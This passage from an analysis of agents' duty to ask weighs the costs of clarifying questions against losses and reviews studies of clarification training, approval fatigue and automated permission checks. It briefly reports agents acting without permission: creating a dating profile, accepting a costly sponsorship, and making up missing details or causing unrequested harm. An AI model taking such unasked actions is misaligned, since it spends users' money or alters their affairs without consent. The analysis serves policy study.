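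This kind of judgment should handle unusual situations better than a list of triggers. But concern for a user's deeper interests could encourage a model to act on preferences it has only inferred. The OpenClaw agent that made Luo a dating profile had correctly guessed that he was looking for love. OpenAI's Spec is firmer about such cases. For example, a model may suggest how to resolve a conflict with a colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

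Askell and Carlsmith accept that firm rules make sense when errors are severe or when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough. Permanent deletions and large payments meet both conditions, because errors there are severe and models in the tests often guessed when they could have asked. These acts are therefore good candidates, by Anthropic's own reasoning, for a fixed rule that the assistant ask first.

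### Delay, nagging, privacy and careless users

People delegate tasks so they don't have to be present, and a question can hold everything up until morning. *c* should include the cost of that delay. Suppose there is a 50% chance the hotel will raise its price by $40 overnight. Waiting adds $20 on average, which brings the cost of the question to $25, still well below the $60 expected loss. If waiting would probably mean losing the last room in the city, the assistant should book it, preferably on terms that let the user cancel. It can also avoid many delays by asking at the start, before the user goes to bed, and by continuing with work that is easy to undo while it waits.

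Asking about trivial things wastes the user's time and can also make an assistant's important questions less useful. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. The formula can account for this with another term, *r*, the chance that a question prevents the mistake. An assistant should then ask when *r* × *p* × *L* > *c*. If the user reads only one prompt in 20, the hotel question is worth $3 instead of $60, which is less than its $5 cost.

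A provider might prefer its assistant to infer what users want from their emails, calendars and past purchases. OpenAI's rule that a model should look for the answer before asking supports this approach. Searching doesn't interrupt the user, but it does intrude on their privacy. To learn whether a traveller needs a step-free room, an assistant might search years of messages and find a diagnosis. Asking reveals only what the traveller chooses to say. Looking up last month's hotel booking to find a preferred bed size is harmless enough, but asking will often be less intrusive than searching when the subject is health, religion, money trouble or relationships.

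A duty to ask places some burden on careless users, who have to answer questions that careful users avoid by giving full instructions. This responds to the remaining objection, that the duty rewards users who type three words and leave the assistant to work out the rest. In this respect, it is fairer than a duty to refund every disappointed user. It also gives the provider a good defence if the assistant clearly showed the cancellation terms and the user approved them without looking. The provider has then met its duty, and the user should normally bear the loss.

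## Does asking work in practice?

Asking helps most when an assistant cannot finish a task without the missing fact. It is a weaker safeguard against unwanted purchases and deletions, because people approve most permission requests and assistants seldom ask about limits nobody mentioned. Current methods could therefore meet part of a duty to ask, with only a modest burden.

### Rewarding useful questions

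The simplest method is to tell a model to ask when a request is ambiguous. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested this on a small Qwen2.5 model with questions about companies' financial tables. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous, for example because they asked for a figure without naming the year. The model asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

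Their own method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It works like this:

1. The model reads a question and can think, ask the user something or answer. It makes five attempts at each question.
2. When the model asks something, GPT-4o plays the user. GPT-4o knows what the user meant, but its instructions are to address only the point raised and to push back on vague questions.
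3. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the right answer is, once with the user's reply and once without it. The more the reply helps, the higher the reward for the question.
4. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request or for failing to ask about an ambiguous one. Answering a clear request directly earns nothing extra.
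5. The model also earns points for how closely its final answer matches the right one. The program then shifts the model towards the attempts that scored best.

The reward in step 3 is proportional to log P(*y* | *h*, *u*) − log P(*y* | *h*), where *y* is the right answer, *h* is the conversation up to and including the question, and *u* is the user's reply. If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40%, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. If the reply only repeats the request, the reward is close to zero.

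In one test question, the user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table gave figures for 2018 and 2019. The untrained model asked for more context, got no new information and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then correctly gave the 2019 figure.

The table compares CIGAsk with other ways of using the same model. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

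| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt the model to ask when needed | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Train on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful questions | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for asking at the right time | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
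| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Asking every time made the answers worse than never asking. CIGAsk did much better, but it still asked many unnecessary questions because most requests were clear. Out of 1,000 requests, 160 would be ambiguous, and CIGAsk would ask about 140 of them. It would also ask about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its questions would be unnecessary. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2 the same way, it asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, which would lower the unnecessary share to about 17%.

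Training the Qwen model took about 22 hours on eight high-end chips, which is little computing power for a large provider. A provider could still object that the method needs training data with known right answers and labels for ambiguity, which are much harder to produce for a particular traveller's best hotel than for a question about a financial table. Li and colleagues also tested only small models.

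### Asking in the middle of a task

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward for agents that carry out simulated retail and airline tasks. They trained a small separate model to decide when to ask the user a question. The model received a reward when the user's answer made their full goal more probable, and no reward when it didn't ask.

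The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly to 23.0%. Allowing more questions helped at first, but then success levelled off or fell. Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra conversation distracts the agent.

Success stayed low mainly because the agents were weak, and asking cannot help much when an agent would fail even if it knew what the user wanted. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and only 18.0% when it had the user's full goal from the start.

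In this system, the questioner runs only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. That works when a search finds nothing, but it is too late to ask once the tool has deleted a folder. A provider with a duty to ask before acting would have to run the questioner before any step that is hard to undo.

An agent also has to identify why it is unsure. It may be unable to tell which of 50 similar shirts best fits the request, or the user may never have mentioned a colour. More searching may settle the choice between shirts, but only the user can supply the colour. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had agents rate two things at each step, their confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request seemed. If the incompleteness score was 0.5 or more out of 1, the agent had to ask the user.

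Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks and scored agents using F1, which falls when an agent fails to ask about an incomplete task or asks about a complete one. In simulated household tasks, Matsnev's method had an average F1 of 0.68 across five models. This was 73% higher than one method that used a single confidence number and 36% higher than another. The average for shopping tasks was lower, at 0.46. GLM-4.7 asked questions in 83% of the incomplete shopping tasks, but GPT-5.1 did so in only 11%.

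The extra reporting slightly reduced task success, which averaged 27.0% across all the tests, compared with 28.6% for the simplest method. Matsnev thinks the models put effort into judging the request that they would otherwise have put into the task. The models were also overconfident, so the numbers they reported were not reliable probabilities. Training may work better than prompting. Matsnev cites an experiment in which training raised a small model's accuracy at clarifying from 36.5% to 65.2%.

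The threshold for asking is a design choice that a court could examine. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%. A provider could stop nearly all of its assistant's questions by changing one number, and it should be able to explain its choice.

### How much success do questions restore?

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much performance agents lose when long instructions have gaps and how much they regain by asking questions. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks and made 285 incomplete versions, each missing one or two pieces of information. They gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who had the full instructions.

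These results cover 100 tasks involving various software tools. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | With gaps, no questions | With gaps, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked | Questions per run, when it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 1.73 |
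| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 1.05 |

The models regained between 43% and 67% of the success they had lost, usually by asking one or two questions. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. In simulated office work, success rose by only four to seven percentage points. In software repair, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and did not improve.

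Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions in 300 runs and its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 points. When they described the user as a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. It asked more than twice as many questions in the second case, but the gain was only about 1.5 times as large.

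The results are less encouraging for expensive or permanent actions, because three attempts are of little use to someone buying a non-refundable ticket. The missing "constraints" in these tasks also differ from the limits that matter most for liability. In one of Pu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a list of the top customers without defining "top". The agent needs that definition to produce the right list, so it has a reason to ask. But it can finish a task without knowing that some files are off limits, which helps explain why AM-Bench found that questions would repair few violations of undisclosed restrictions.

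AppWorld-UL, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of simulated everyday apps, tests approval more directly, with 102 tasks in which the agent must check with the user before going ahead. The best agent, using Qwen 3.7 Max, succeeded in 67.7% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 60.8%. On tasks that combined two or three reasons to consult the user, the best success rate was 35.7%.

Even the approval tasks may be easier than noticing an unstated limit, because the user sometimes tells the agent when to check. In one task, the user is buying things for a forgetful brother and asks the agent to compare the total price with the money the brother sent. Heyneman gave his agent no comparable instruction about sponsorships.

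### What happens with real users?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 stops by Claude and 500,000 interruptions by users. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval in 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct something (32%). Claude probably should have asked a question before some of those interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study does not measure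 how many losses the questions prevented.

People who had used the agent for 750 sessions let it work without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for a programmer at a desk, but someone who is asleep while an agent negotiates can't step in.

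Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They could be reading the prompts and still approve this many, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they see something they can judge. A plan tells them more about the result than a single command does.

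An experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence that people approve by habit. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so people may be more careful with their own work. It is harder to attribute the decline over a session to these low stakes, because the testers also had little to lose at the start.

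A confirmation step is worth less when users catch fewer mistakes. In the hotel example, where a question cost $5, asking a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes would save about $8 on average, so it would still be worthwhile. At the 5% rate from late in a session, asking would save less than it cost.

Anthropic has now replaced most prompts with an automated check for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that the other 11% would still have gone through. Cursor says its similar check interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in that mode. That is a light burden, though the figure doesn't show whether the interruptions came at the right time.

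An automated check suits limits that nearly everyone shares, such as not wanting to lose a whole drive. It cannot account for one traveller's dislike of a particular hotel chain unless it has a record of that dislike.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its data support the argument. The data are also consistent with a narrower rule that requires approval only for actions users cannot undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so these prompts would be rare enough that users might still read them.

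### Simulated users make asking look easier

Most of the training and testing described above used language models to play the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes growing evidence that these models are poor substitutes for people, because their messages are too predictable, cooperative and well organised.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users tended to give complete information early and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course instead of objecting. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people.

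The error does not always go in that direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made moderately difficult retail tasks look too easy and the hardest ones look too difficult. On one group of moderate tasks, the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with Americans. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people.

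Success was also more common for white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, at nearly 19 percentage points. The study did not measure clarifying questions separately, but an assistant that misunderstands some users' requests may well misunderstand their answers too.

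Poor answers can also spoil the training. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller simulated user, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. The smaller simulator's reply matched the user's intention in only one of eight cases checked. Real users won't usually be that unreliable, but they do misread questions and change their minds.

### When the user has no answer, or the assistant has no question

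A simulated user has a prepared answer to every important question, so these tests cannot show what happens when people have not yet formed a preference. Someone who has never had to cancel a trip may say that flexibility doesn't matter, then regret it. Pu and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that users with complex tasks may not know which details the agent needs.

An assistant can make such questions easier to answer by showing real options. A traveller can answer "The flexible ticket costs $40 more. Do you want it?" more easily than "Do you want a flexible ticket?" because the first question includes the price. No study here tests whether asking this way prevents more regret, but the high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people often recognise what they don't want when they see it.

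Sometimes the assistant doesn't ask because it fails to detect that a request is incomplete or impossible, and it proceeds as if it had a valid solution. Chen and colleagues list this among the common failures in AppWorld-UL. In other cases, the agent detects the problem but makes up the missing information. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording, such as "the file" or "an appropriate color", could mislead agents more than omitting the detail entirely, because it let them make a confident wrong assumption.

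An agent can ask a good question and still make a mistake. Some agents in AppWorld-UL received a useful answer and then forgot an earlier part of the request. Others asked several things at once and matched the replies to the wrong questions. When Pu and colleagues had a model review the agents' questions, the most common fault it found was combining several questions in one.

### What should a legal standard measure?

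Questions are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of care. A provider could meet a minimum by having its assistant ask "Any other preferences?" before every task. Li and colleagues' model gave its worst answers when it always asked. In Deng and colleagues' study, the untrained questioner asked twice as many questions as the trained one, but its questions didn't help. The count is a better measure of the burden on users.

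The quality of a question is a better measure for a dispute over a single loss. CIGAsk scores a question by comparing the likely result with and without the user's reply. A court deciding whether a missing question caused a loss would similarly ask whether the answer would have changed what the assistant did. Heyneman probably would not have mentioned sponsorships if his agent had asked whether he had any preferences about Davos, but he could have stopped the agent if it had asked whether to accept a price of 24,000 francs.

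In hindsight, almost any question the assistant didn't ask can look obvious. The training program has the right answer when it scores a question, and by the time of a lawsuit the court knows what the user wanted. The court should ask what information the assistant had before it acted, which the interaction log can help to show.

A court or regulator should judge a provider's design by the losses it prevents. The provider could have real people run the same tasks with and without a question step, and record the unwanted actions, the losses they caused and the time users spent answering. In this test, a question would count as useful only if the user read, understood and answered it, and the assistant followed the answer. The provider should also report results separately for different groups of users, since a good average could hide the kind of gap that Seshadri and colleagues found.

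No provider appears to have published such a test for purchases or deletions. The closest is Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, and people who approve each step may be doing riskier work. A provider could run a fairer test by randomly assigning volunteers to each mode and giving them test accounts, so that wrong guesses cost nobody money.
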